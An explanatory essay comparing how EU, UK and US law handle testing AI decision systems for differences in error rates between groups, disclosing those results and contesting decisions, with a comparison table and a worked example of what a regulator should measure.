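In late 2026, most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as high-risk. The rules for such uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original dates were August 2026 for uses like CV-sorting, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, and August 2027 for regulated products.

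The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. But a private employer could keep using a CV-sorting tool released in November 2027 for years without the rules covering it.

Once the rules apply, providers must examine their data for bias. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, as CMS's *EU AI Act questions and answers* explains. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. These instructions go to the organisation using the system, so a bank might learn that its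 software performs worse for migrants without having to tell them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people affected by a high-risk system's output can require the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant could learn why a bank refused her but not that it wrongly refuses people like her more often. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right will probably have limited practical effect, partly because it covers only high-risk systems. It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet, because the Omnibus delayed the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 86 itself.

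Anyone with reason to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The Omnibus also strengthened the position of public bodies that enforce equality law, which can obtain a system's documentation through that authority. This could help groups whose members never learn that they have a case.

Critics disagree about whether the Act requires too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it requires too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Because of the delay, people will face another year or more of decisions by systems that nobody has to test for differences between groups.

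Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Public Sector Equality Duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect discrimination and equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

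The duty therefore gives public bodies a strong reason to test systems on each group, but it does not set a maximum error rate or generally require them to publish the results. It mostly does not apply to private companies, though people can still sue them for discrimination.

The United States has no general federal law on testing AI systems for differences between groups. Federal civil rights law covers discrimination by AI systems in areas such as employment, and the ongoing case against Workday shows that applicants can sue. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Many unequal error rates fall into this category, so people now depend more on private lawsuits and the states.

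New York City employers may use software to screen job applicants only if it has had an independent audit within the past year. They must publish how often the software selects people by sex and race, but the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The audit compares selection rates instead of error rates. Employers must tell applicants how to request another process, but they don't have to provide one. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. State rules can change quickly. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and postponed it the next year, before it took effect.

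| | Testing by group | Telling people the results | Contesting a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Checks for bias in high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Group performance "when appropriate", to the organisation using the system | Explanation and complaint under the AI Act; human review of many fully automated decisions under data protection law |
| UK | Public bodies must consider bias, but there is no set test | No general duty to publish error rates | Human review of significant fully automated decisions |
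| US | No general federal duty; audits of hiring software in New York City | Selection rates in New York City | Lenders must give reasons for refusals; California businesses have until January 2027 to offer an opt-out or human appeal for many important decisions |

None of these laws clearly gives a person the right to know how often a system is wrong about people like her.

### What a regulator should measure

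A regulator that wants calibrated trust needs to know how often a system is wrong for each group, how often people in that group think it is wrong, and whether they follow its correct answers more often than its incorrect ones. It should also record what alternatives to the system they have. A survey that asks everyone how much they trust AI doesn't provide any of this information.

Suppose the tax office replaces the 94% accuracy figure on its home page with a separate figure for each group. People in the well-served group then expect the app to be right 96% of the time, which it is, and migrants expect 78%, close to the true 76%. Average trust barely changes, from 94% to 94.2%, but the average gap between expected and actual accuracy falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.2. A regulator that tracked only average trust would think the change had achieved nothing. If it tracked only migrants'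 trust, it would see a fall from 94% to 78% and think the change had done harm.

When people cannot refuse a system, whether they follow its answers is not a useful measure of their trust. The regulator should instead ask them how likely they think a mistake is and whether they would expect someone to correct it, then compare their answers with the operator's records and with random checks the regulator does itself. If they expect no help and the records show that appeals by people like them usually fail, the regulator should fix the appeals process rather than try to change their expectations.

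Agencies respond to the targets they are given. If a regulator rewarded the tax office for raising migrants' trust, the office would have a reason to keep the 94% figure on its home page.
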